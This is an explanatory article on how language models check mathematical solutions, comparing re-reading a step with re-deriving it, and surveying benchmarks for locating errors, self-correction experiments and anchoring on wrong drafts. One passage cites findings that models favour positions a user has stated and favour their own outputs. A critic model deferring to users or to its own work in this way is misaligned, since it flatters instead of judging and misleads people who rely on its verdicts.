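# Re-reading versus independently re-deriving a step when a language model checks mathematics

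## Two ways to check a written step

A language model can check a line of a mathematical solution by reading it and judging whether it is right, or by working the line out for itself and comparing the two results. Reading is quicker, but the model has the author's result in view throughout. The questions are which check catches more errors, why, and how much work each takes.

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, in a way it has learned from a very large body of earlier text. When it solves a problem, it usually writes out its working before the answer, and researchers call this working a chain of thought. Reasoning models are recent systems trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. To make a chain of thought checkable, researchers split it into numbered steps, each of which ideally draws one conclusion. Where they split it is partly a matter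 of convention. When building *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models divided their working so unevenly that every solution had to be re-paragraphed by another model before the experts saw it.

The draft is the solution being checked, whoever wrote it, and the critic is the language model that judges it. The author and critic may be two different models or the same model called twice.

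### Why anyone wants a model to check mathematics

Models now write mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. The next day, according to a news item on Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page, the company withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

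Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The other results rest on ordinary written argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the part that Lean has not checked.

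Length is the other difficulty. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports his remark that no human could check it in print. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers on it.

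The core of Lean's checker is a small piece of code that tests each inference against the axioms of logic, regardless of how plausible a line looks. But somebody has to put the proof into Lean first, and most mathematics, from homework to more than half of OpenAI's main results, is written in prose and formulas. A language model can read those directly, though it offers no comparable guarantee. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking ChatGPT about OpenAI's release. ChatGPT's reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Right or wrong, that verdict alone doesn't show whether the model had worked through the proof or merely looked it over.

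Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, but that AI-written arguments look convincing whether or not they are correct. A check that relies on how a step looks is therefore less reliable.

### What the critic sees and what it must produce

Three kinds of check differ in what the critic is shown and what it must write before it gives a verdict.

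| Check | What the critic sees | What it produces before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The problem, the earlier steps, and the step with its stated result | No result of its own, only comments on what it has read |
| Re-deriving | The premises of one step and the aim of that step | Its own result for the step, which it then compares with the draft's |
| Re-solving | The statement of the whole problem | Its own solution, whose outcome it then compares with the draft's |

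A derivation is blind if the critic makes it without access to the result or working it is meant to check. Re-deriving and re-solving need not be blind. A critic can work out a step afresh with the draft's answer in view, but that answer may bias the new calculation towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

Most published instructions for critics ask for a re-reading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), for example, the critic receives the problem, the steps so far and the next proposed step. It writes a few short sentences of reasoning, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether that step contains an error. For their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues gave the critic the entire solution and asked for a paragraph-by-paragraph review, using instructions that *Step-KTO* (2025) reproduces.

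Re-reading can still involve arithmetic. The first of those two sets of instructions includes verifying all calculations, which a diligent critic might do by multiplying out a bracket in the draft's result to see whether it gives the previous line. This is a good check, but it is still re-reading, because the critic starts from the draft's result instead of deriving its own from the premises. The wording of a request also doesn't determine which kind of check a model performs, since a reasoning model told only to review a solution may derive some of the steps afresh in its working-out.

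### One wrong line, checked both ways

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, print a complete draft with a single faulty line. The problem concerns the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z equals 1/6. A complex number x + yi corresponds to the point (x, y) in the plane, so the condition picks out a curve, and the task is to find the area inside it. In condensed form the draft runs:

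- Step 0: write z as x + yi.
- Step 1: the real part of 1/z is 1/6.
- Step 2: that real part equals x/(x² + y²).
- Step 3: so x/(x² + y²) = 1/6.
- Step 4: cross-multiplying gives 6x = x² + y².
- Step 5: completing the square gives (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4.
- Step 6: this is a circle with centre (3/2, 0) and radius 3/2.
- Step 7: the area is 9π/4.

Step 5 is wrong. Completing the square turns x² − 6x into the square of a bracket minus a constant, and the number in the bracket should be half of 6. The draft has 3/2 instead of 3, perhaps because its author halved 6 twice. Since (x − 3)² = x² − 6x + 9, the correct line is (x − 3)² + y² = 9. The circle has centre (3, 0) and radius 3, so its area is 9π, four times what the draft gives.

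Suppose that a critic re-reads step 5. The line before it is a quadratic equation in x and y, so completing the square is the right operation. The result has the standard form of a circle. The right-hand side, 9/4, is the square of 3/2, as it must be for a circle that touches the vertical axis at the origin. Step 6 reads off the centre and radius correctly, and step 7 applies the area formula correctly, so the end of the solution is consistent. The critic passes the step because all these observations are true, even though none of them involves halving 6.

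A casual spot check might miss the mistake, because the point (0, 0) satisfies the equations in both step 4 and step 5. The point (6, 0) would have exposed it, because it satisfies the equation in step 4 (36 = 36) but not the one in step 5 (81/4 ≠ 9/4). But the critic has to do some work on step 4 before it can choose that point.

A blind re-derivation gives the critic only the equation 6x = x² + y² and the aim of the step, which is to put the equation into the standard form of a circle. In the example that Miao and colleagues print, the model squared half of 6 to get 9 and arrived at (x − 3)² + y² = 9. The draft has 3/2 where this equation has 3. The model's working was somewhat clumsy, since it added and subtracted 9 on both sides, which changes nothing, and then jumped to the right equation. But the check needed only a result derived independently of the draft.

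One example from 2023 shows that the two checks can give different results, but not how often they do. Re-deriving can also fail. If the critic had also halved 6 twice, its result would have matched the draft's and the step would have passed. In a shared error like this, the author and critic reach the same wrong result. A critic that makes a mistake while re-deriving a correct step may also reject that step.

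### Steps that follow and are still false

Steps 6 and 7 of the draft are false statements about the curve, but their reasoning is valid. A circle with the equation in step 5 would have radius 3/2, and a circle of that radius has area 9π/4. A step is conditionally correct if it follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Miao and colleagues check each step for this property. They reason that if every step is conditionally correct and the last one gives an answer in the required form, the whole solution is correct. The critic can therefore assume that everything before the current step is correct.

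However, checking step 6 alone cannot reveal the mistake in step 5. A critic that re-derives step 6 from the draft's own equation will also get a radius of 3/2 and will correctly accept the step. A critic that instead solves the whole problem correctly will get 9π where the draft has 9π/4. That mismatch is grounds to reject the draft, but it does not show which line contains the mistake.

Researchers disagree about how to label steps that depend on an earlier error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics, defines such steps as incorrect, so steps 5, 6 and 7 would all count as wrong. One set of instructions in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tells the critic to flag a sentence only if it contains an incorrect calculation, so the critic would not flag step 5. *Scaling Generative Verifiers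 For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) instructs its critic to stop checking a line of argument after finding an error that breaks it, but to continue checking any independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases.

These differences affect how a critic is scored. Accepting a wrong step is a miss, and rejecting a correct step is a false alarm. If the critic accepts step 6, that is a miss under the *Hard2Verify* definition but a correct verdict under conditional correctness. If it rejects step 6 for its bad premise, that is a correct verdict under the *Hard2Verify* definition but a false alarm under conditional correctness.

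Step 5 is wrong under all of these conventions, which is why many tests ask only for the earliest error. In first-error location, as Zheng and colleagues define it, the critic receives a problem and a draft with steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. In the circle example, the critic should return 5. A critic that returns −1 or 6 has missed the error, and one that returns 4 has raised a false alarm.

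A draft from their own collection has the same shape. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which n degrees has the same cosine as 568 degrees. Step 1 correctly reduces 568 to 208. Step 2 then claims that an angle and 180 degrees minus that angle have equal cosines, when in fact those cosines have opposite signs, and so reaches −28 degrees. The next step turns −28 into 28 by a perfectly valid rule. The expert label is 2. (The correct value of n is 152.)

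A critic that accepts every draft raises no false alarms but misses every error, so a useful score has to count both kinds of failure. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on drafts with an error and drafts without one, then take the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). The critic that accepts everything gets 100% on the sound drafts, 0% on the flawed ones and 0% overall. A critic with accuracies of 90% and 30% gets 45%, well below the plain average of 60%.

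Checking only the final answer would be simpler, but it misses many errors. Among drafts with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 51.8% of those for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. A critic that re-solves the problem and compares only final answers would miss these errors.

The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors in finished solutions, not solve the problems themselves. They still told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which slowed their work and lowered the quality of their labels. The team then gave them reference solutions, known to be correct, to compare with the drafts. This is feedback from annotators, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people also find it hard to check a solution by reading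 alone. A critic checking a new proof has no reference solution, so it must first derive any result it compares with the draft.

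## Finding a mistake and correcting it are different abilities

Early attempts to have models improve their own work treated checking and fixing as one process, in which the model wrote a draft, reviewed it and answered again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this procedure with a separate prompt for each step and no outside information about whether the draft was right. The model could see its draft throughout, so neither the review nor the new answer was blind.

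On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The GPT-4 and Llama-2 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's first drop amounts to eight questions. The wording of the review request made a large difference to Llama-2, which still scored 58.0% after one round with the mildest of three wordings. But none of the three raised Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo above its starting accuracy.

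Earlier papers had reported gains from a similar procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the answer key, which the experimenters had used to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With this rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's to 84.3%. The rule protects every correct answer because the model never has to revise one. Without it, GPT-3.5 was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

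Another experiment compared two ways of using nine answers from an early version of GPT-3.5, which got 76.7% of the GSM8K problems right with a single answer. When three copies of the model read and criticised one another's answers over two rounds, accuracy reached 83.0%. When the model solved each problem nine times without seeing its other answers, and the most common answer was used, accuracy reached 88.2%.

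### Measuring how well models find mistakes

A revision may fail because the model does not notice the mistake, or because it notices the mistake but cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, measured the two abilities separately. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 drafts by Google's PaLM 2, each with its first mistake labeled. The drafts cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a given sequence of brackets ("Dyck languages").

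People without special training labelled 300 drafts for each task except the bracket puzzles, which a program mostly labelled. At least three people went through each draft and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement on the four hand-labelled tasks was between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes are unambiguous and that people can find them without expertise. However, the annotators also saw the correct final answer, a clue that a critic normally lacks.

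One of the drafts sorts the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. It correctly puts credulity and hypochlorite before the two words beginning with p, and phone before ponderosa. Its fourth step combines these results but leaves out hypochlorite, giving credulity, phone, ponderosa. The fifth step still lists all four words in the right order. The label is 4, the step with the mistake, even though the final answer is correct.

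Tyen and colleagues tested first-error location in three ways, always with three worked examples in the prompt:

- **Whole draft:** the critic reads the entire draft and replies with a step number, or "No" if it finds no mistake.
- **Step verdicts:** the critic reads the draft up to a given step and replies only whether that step is correct. The experimenters repeat this for every step and take the first rejected step as the critic's answer.
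- **Step verdicts with reasoning:** the procedure is the same, but the critic writes out a chain of thought before each verdict.

GPT-4 had the best result, 52.87% across all tasks, when prompted for a plain verdict on each step. With their best prompts, GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.33%, PaLM 2 24.65% and GPT-3.5 14.78%. On multistep arithmetic, the task closest to ordinary mathematics, GPT-4 scored between 41% and 44% with every prompt.

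| GPT-4 on multistep arithmetic | Whole draft | Step verdicts | Step verdicts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Drafts with a mistake | 41.6% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Drafts without a mistake | 53.2% | 46.8% | 27.4% |

Written reasoning helped GPT-4 locate slightly more of the arithmetic mistakes, but it also led GPT-4 to report mistakes in nearly three quarters of the clean drafts. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because GPT-4 makes more judgements, each of which is another chance to object. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will pass a clean draft of five steps 77% of the time and one of 24 steps only 29% of the time. The bracket drafts average 24.5 steps, and GPT-4's accuracy on the clean ones fell from 98% with the whole-draft prompt to 14% with written reasoning.

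The effect of written reasoning also varied widely between tasks. It raised GPT-4's score on the swapping puzzles from 65% to 91%, and lowered its score on the ordering puzzles from 68% to 10%. But all three prompts gave the critic the result of the step, so the experiment measured how well models find mistakes, with or without an explanation, when they are given the mistaken result.

### Repairing a mistake at a known place

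For the repair experiment, Tyen and colleagues supplied the location of the mistake from the labels and had PaLM 2 mend its own drafts. They worked as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a draft at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the most probable continuation each time.
2. The experimenters look up the first mistake. If there is none, they leave the draft alone.
3. If there is one, they cut the draft just before the mistake and have PaLM 2 write the next step again. This time they use temperature 1, which allows more variety.
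4. They generate up to eight versions of the step and keep one that differs from the original.
5. PaLM 2 writes the rest of the solution from the new step, again at temperature 0.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the cut at a randomly chosen place.

| Task | Wrong answers put right: known place | Wrong answers put right: random place | Right answers spoiled: known place | Right answers spoiled: random place |
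|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordering from clues | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Restarting a solution from a random step sometimes corrects a wrong answer by luck, but restarting from the known mistake corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding the mistake is the main obstacle to self-correction, and that models can correct a mistake well enough once given its location.

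The design supports a narrower conclusion. After the cut, PaLM 2's prompt held only the problem and the steps before the mistake, so PaLM 2 neither diagnosed nor edited the wrong step. It wrote a new step from correct premises, which is a blind re-derivation at a place that somebody else had found. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising" because the repair needs only the ability that produced the draft. If the wrong step had stayed in the prompt, it might have influenced the new one, even if it had been labelled as wrong.

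The finding test and the repair test therefore differed in both the task and what the model could see. The critic in the finding test gave a verdict with the wrong result in view, while PaLM 2 in the repair test wrote a new step without seeing that result. Tyen and colleagues did not test whether a critic could find mistakes by re-deriving each step without seeing the original result and then comparing the two, so their low scores for finding mistakes are weak evidence of how that method would perform.

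The experiment also shows a risk in having a model check a step by re-deriving it. PaLM 2 often wrote the same step again, so the experimenters generated several versions and discarded the repeats. They could do this because they already knew from the labels that the step was wrong. A critic has no such labels, so whenever PaLM 2 repeated its mistake, a check by the same model would have missed it.

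The claim that models "can correct" mistakes also needs qualification. Even when PaLM 2 was given the location of the mistake, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. On arithmetic, it corrected 46 of 255 wrong drafts (18%), while its best score for locating the mistake was 24%. These percentages measure different things, but they don't show that PaLM 2 is poor at finding mistakes and good at correcting them. The experiment does show that giving the model the correct location helps much more than giving it a random one. Some of the failures may also come from new mistakes that PaLM 2 made later in the draft, since the procedure allowed only one correction per draft.

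The choice of drafts makes the procedure look safer than it would be in ordinary use. About 85% of the sampled answers for each task were wrong, so there were few right answers to spoil. Suppose a model starts with accuracy a, and the procedure corrects a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − a)g − as. With the figures for swapped objects, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%, as Tyen and colleagues point out. The procedure lowers accuracy if the model starts above g/(g + s), which is about 87% here. The value of s is uncertain because it comes from only 45 correct drafts for this task, of which the procedure spoiled three (6.7%).

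Tyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are artificial. This makes the labels reliable, but none of the puzzles requires the solver to choose an approach or justify a general claim, as a proof does.

They then asked how accurate a critic would have to be for the repair procedure to help without labels. In a simulation that supplied the correct location only some of the time, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. GPT-4's 52.87% is below that range, and so are the scores of a smaller version of PaLM 2 that they trained specifically to find mistakes. They trained it on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task, and its best score was 38%. On arithmetic it scored 26%, compared with 22% for the larger PaLM 2 with the whole-draft prompt.

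Samanta and colleagues tested whether models can locate their own mistakes. They had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write solutions one self-contained step at a time. Whenever the final answer was wrong, they asked the model for its first wrong step, removed that step and everything after it, and let the model continue. The remaining steps were all correct in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when the model had written its solution as continuous text. Restarts from correct steps succeeded two to four times as often as restarts that kept the mistake.

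These figures are less reliable than those for BIG-Bench Mistake, because three other models supplied the reference locations of the mistakes, and they agreed unanimously on only 51% of the solutions. The experimenters had also used the answer key to select the wrong solutions. When the models had to decide for themselves which answers needed correcting, in a single round of self-checking they changed 10.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of their wrong answers. Knowing that a mistake exists is therefore a large part of the problem, separate from knowing where it is.

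### First-error location since 2024

The 2023 models are long out of date, and the puzzles were not mathematics in the full sense. In 2024, *ProcessBench* became the usual benchmark for locating the first error. Zheng and colleagues reported its combined score for flawed and sound drafts for two OpenAI models: 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. o1-mini did better on both kinds of draft. On the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it located 74.8% of the errors and correctly accepted 91.7% of the sound drafts, compared with 45.2% and 65.6% for GPT-4o.

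Zheng and colleagues print one critique that suggests how a reasoning model might gain this advantage. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, was checking the draft that wrongly gives an angle and 180 degrees minus that angle the same cosine. It considered several true identities without deciding whether the claim was correct, then tested it on 30 degrees. It calculated the cosine of 150 degrees as −√3/2, the negative of the cosine of 30 degrees, and correctly identified the draft's claim as the first error. The model had calculated a value itself and compared it with what the draft claimed. One example doesn't show how often reasoning models do this.

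Training in mathematics did not by itself make a model good at checking solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised mathematical model, scored 45.5 on *ProcessBench*, while the general model of the same size and generation scored 61.2. On problems from the MATH dataset, the specialised model accepted 94.3% of the correct solutions but located only 36.0% of the errors.

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, is a much harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 drafts, which answer 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in these drafts. More than three quarters of the drafts answer open-ended questions, so a critic can seldom rely on a remembered final answer. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, scored 2.5 here.

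| Critic on *Hard2Verify* | Flawed drafts rejected | First error located | Sound drafts cleared when locating | Combined score for location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 63% | 79% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80% | 49% | 79% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 53% | 52% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 26% | 81% | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 1% | 98% | 2.5 |

GPT-5 rejected almost every flawed draft but named the first wrong step in fewer than two thirds of them. Part of this gap arises because the two figures come from different prompts. The rejection prompt asks for a verdict on every step, while the location prompt asks only for the number of the first wrong step. When the experimenters took the location from the step-by-step verdicts instead, GPT-5's combined score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 62.8, but the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. As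 in the 2023 experiments, checking each step more closely helped some critics and hurt others.

The weakest critics on *Hard2Verify* all failed by accepting nearly every step. Critics' scores roughly followed how well the models solve very hard problems. *Hard2Verify* suggests that a critic may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check at all. That would make sense if finding an error depends on working out what the step should have given. But the evidence is a rough correlation across models that also differ in size and training, and the specialised Qwen model shows that skill at mathematics is not enough.

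The same experimenters also had the three models that wrote the drafts check their own work. On most problems, a model judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The experimenters took this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that accepts every step judges the same share correctly as it wrote correctly. A higher share shows only that the model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

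More reasoning helped the critic. On the step-by-step version of the test, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain. These results fit the idea that critics need to work steps out, although a longer chain of thought could also include more careful reading.

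Many errors in proofs are flaws in reasoning rather than wrong numbers. In one *Hard2Verify* draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that an equality holds at a single point and then treats it as holding everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the leap. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. Faulty reasoning and incomplete or badly connected arguments accounted for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 and a smaller model accepted. The faulty reasoning category includes miscalculations as well as unjustified leaps, so this figure doesn't show how many errors a fresh calculation would have exposed.

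Results for the models of 2026 mostly concern verdicts on every step, a slightly different task from locating the first error. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer critics on *Hard2Verify* and reported combined scores of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8 the year before. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it objected to a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. All four models now have successors, so these scores may understate what the best critics can do.

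Locating the first error is still an open research problem. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) still uses both benchmarks and treats flagging the wrong step and accepting a flawed draft as separate failures. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the task as difficult even for strong critics, though it cites benchmark papers from 2025 for this. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that the task remains difficult even with a reference solution.

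Wang and colleagues also tested repair, using a different design from the 2023 one. An open model, Nemotron-3-Super, wrote 1,920 solutions to 30 competition problems, and a panel of other models marked the steps it judged faulty. Nemotron then solved each marked problem again from scratch, with its old solution still in the prompt. When given only the locations of the suspect steps, it corrected 146 of 372 wrong answers and changed 27 of 505 correct answers to wrong ones. When also given an explanation of what was wrong and how serious it was, it corrected 181 and changed 18 to wrong ones. Both conditions included the locations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowing them from the effect of trying again. It does show that adding explanations helped more than giving locations alone, although Nemotron still left just over half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

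## How a shown solution pulls the critic toward its numbers

Nemotron-3-Super retried its problems with its old solution in the prompt, whereas PaLM 2 wrote each replacement step without the original in its prompt. If a wrong result in the prompt changes what a model calculates, a critic that re-derives a step with the draft's number in its prompt will disagree with that number less often than a critic without it.

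### Anchoring and four things that resemble it

Anchoring is the pull of a presented result or line of working on the critic's own calculation or verdict. An experimenter can measure it in a calculation by running the same model on the same step many times, half of them blind and half with the draft's result in view. If the model reaches the draft's wrong result in a share p of the blind attempts and a share q of the attempts with the draft in view, the anchoring effect is q − p. In the circle example, a model that wrote the draft's 3/2 instead of 3 in 5% of blind attempts and 40% of attempts with the draft in view would show an effect of 35 percentage points. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of anchoring, because the draft may have distracted the model into a different mistake.

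Anchoring in verdicts is harder to measure, because a critic cannot judge a result without seeing it. An experimenter can compare the share of wrong steps that a critic accepts after only reading them with the share it would accept after first re-deriving them blind. But a critic that approves steps without calculating anything would also produce a gap.

A critic may also accept a wrong number because it cannot do the calculation. In that case it will also fail when it solves the problem without seeing the solution, usually giving varied wrong answers. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* allows this comparison because it reports tests of the same models on both solving problems and locating errors in existing solutions. If a critic can solve a problem but misses the error in a draft, inability to do the mathematics does not explain the miss.

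When a blind critic shares the author's misconception, it makes the same mistake, so p is already high and q is hardly higher. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a likely example. A problem asks how many pennies a girl has after she starts with 10 quarters and 17 pennies and her parents give her more pennies. ChatGPT took "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters, which gave her 267 pennies at the start. When the same model checked solutions step by step, it could not detect this kind of misreading. ChatGPT had misread the problem without seeing any draft, so hiding the draft from the critic might not have helped.

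The other two effects that resemble anchoring depend on who appears to have written or endorsed the draft. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models favour positions a user has stated and favour their own outputs. To test for deference to a user, an experimenter can keep the draft the same and change who endorses it. Deference should fade when nobody does, whereas anchoring should remain even if the prompt says the draft is wrong. To test for a preference for its own output, the experimenter can put the same error in a draft by the critic and a draft by another model. A critic that is lenient only toward its own draft has this preference, while anchoring should appear with both drafts.

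The results of these tests are easier to interpret if the experimenter chooses which wrong number the solution contains. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) has this kind of control because its solutions to the 2025 US olympiad contain planted errors, although the errors are meant to test whether graders notice specific flaws.

### A critic that approved almost everything

Ling and colleagues also ran an early test of how readily a model accepts complete solutions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a problem and a solution it had generated earlier, and asked whether the reasoning was correct, adding "Let's think step by step". The test covered six sets of problems, four of them mathematical. For each set, they used 50 solutions that human annotators had judged sound and 50 they had judged flawed.

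Across the six sets, the model accepted 96% to 100% of the sound solutions and 94% to 98% of the flawed ones. It caught 12 of the 300 flawed solutions. With two worked examples in the prompt, it caught 22, but 13 of these were in one set of questions about dates. Its overall accuracy was close to 50%, which is what a critic would get by accepting everything.

Some flawed solutions may have been hard to reject because they ended in the right answer. One problem was to find how much likelier a die is to show more than 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The correct probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 25 percentage points. The model's solution has the wrong probabilities, 1/3 and 1/12, but they differ by the same amount. Ling and colleagues also counted replies such as "not applicable" as a yes, which slightly favoured acceptance.

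Their explanation was that a complete solution contains too much material that is irrelevant to any one step. They tested this by having the model check steps individually, with one worked example in the prompt. When the prompt included everything before the step, the model caught 48% of the errors and accepted 66% of the sound reasoning. When it included only the premises the step needed, these figures rose to 54% and 85%. Irrelevant material therefore did some harm, mostly by causing false alarms. The worked example mattered more for catching errors, since without it the model caught only 31% of them, even with the shorter prompt.

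These results don't show whether anchoring was involved. GPT-3.5-turbo saw the step's result in every condition, and no blind run measured how often it would have made the same mistakes without seeing that result. The acceptance rates could reflect anchoring, an inability to catch the mistakes, or a general tendency to accept steps.

### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in view

A much larger experiment has a blind baseline. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two of general and scientific questions, one of programming questions, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the competition problems because of the cost.

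For each task, Cheng and colleagues first had the open models solve every problem without a draft. They used wrong solutions from the three best performers as drafts, so that the drafts would be competent attempts. They kept only problems for which these three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Every model then attempted each remaining problem 16 times without a draft, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt and 16 times with two.

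When the prompt included drafts, the model had to check each one step by step for fatal mistakes and declare it correct or incorrect. It then had to write its own complete solution, in which it could reuse any sound ideas.

| Model and task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
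| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2025 | 78.37% | 61.54% | 50.96% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.48% | 43.40% | 25.47% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2024 | 21.88% | 22.27% | 26.95% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 87.50% | 81.73% | 82.69% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 88.75% | 88.13% | 86.25% |

On problems from AIME and HMMT, American mathematics competitions for school students, most of the open models lost between 10 and 20 percentage points when shown one wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost far more, falling from 83 correct attempts out of 160 to 28 on AIME 2024. GPT-5 got 12 fewer attempts right out of 208 on AIME 2025, and its score hardly changed on AIME 2024. Each competition set contains only 10 to 21 problems, so differences as small as GPT-5's may depend on which problems qualified.

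GPT-OSS-20B solved about half of the AIME 2024 problems without seeing a draft, so inability cannot explain its losses. It also supplied none of the drafts, which came from three other models, so the losses cannot be due to a preference for its own output. Deference to the draft is an unlikely cause too, because the model was told to look for mistakes and was given no assurance that the draft was reliable.

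Distraction is harder to rule out. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft first, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.25% on AIME 2024 with the same kind of draft in view. It then lost about 11 points instead of 34, so most of the original drop occurred only when the model also had to write a review. They suggest that the review makes the reply longer, which can itself lower performance. The instruction did not have this effect on every model. Nemotron-32B scored about the same on AIME 2024 with or without the instruction, and scored 10 points higher with it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

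Correct drafts generally raised scores, so the extra text alone was not the problem. But this control is imperfect because a correct draft also contains the answer.

### How close the new answer stays to the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether a model's new mistakes resemble those in the draft, which accuracy does not show. The player combines four whole numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. An answer can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two answers is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one number or operation.

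Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the target is 24, and a draft proposes (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. The correct answer (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) differs from the draft in one operation, so its distance is 1. Another correct answer, (3 × 4) + (6 × 2), is at a distance of 3 because two numbers and one operation differ.

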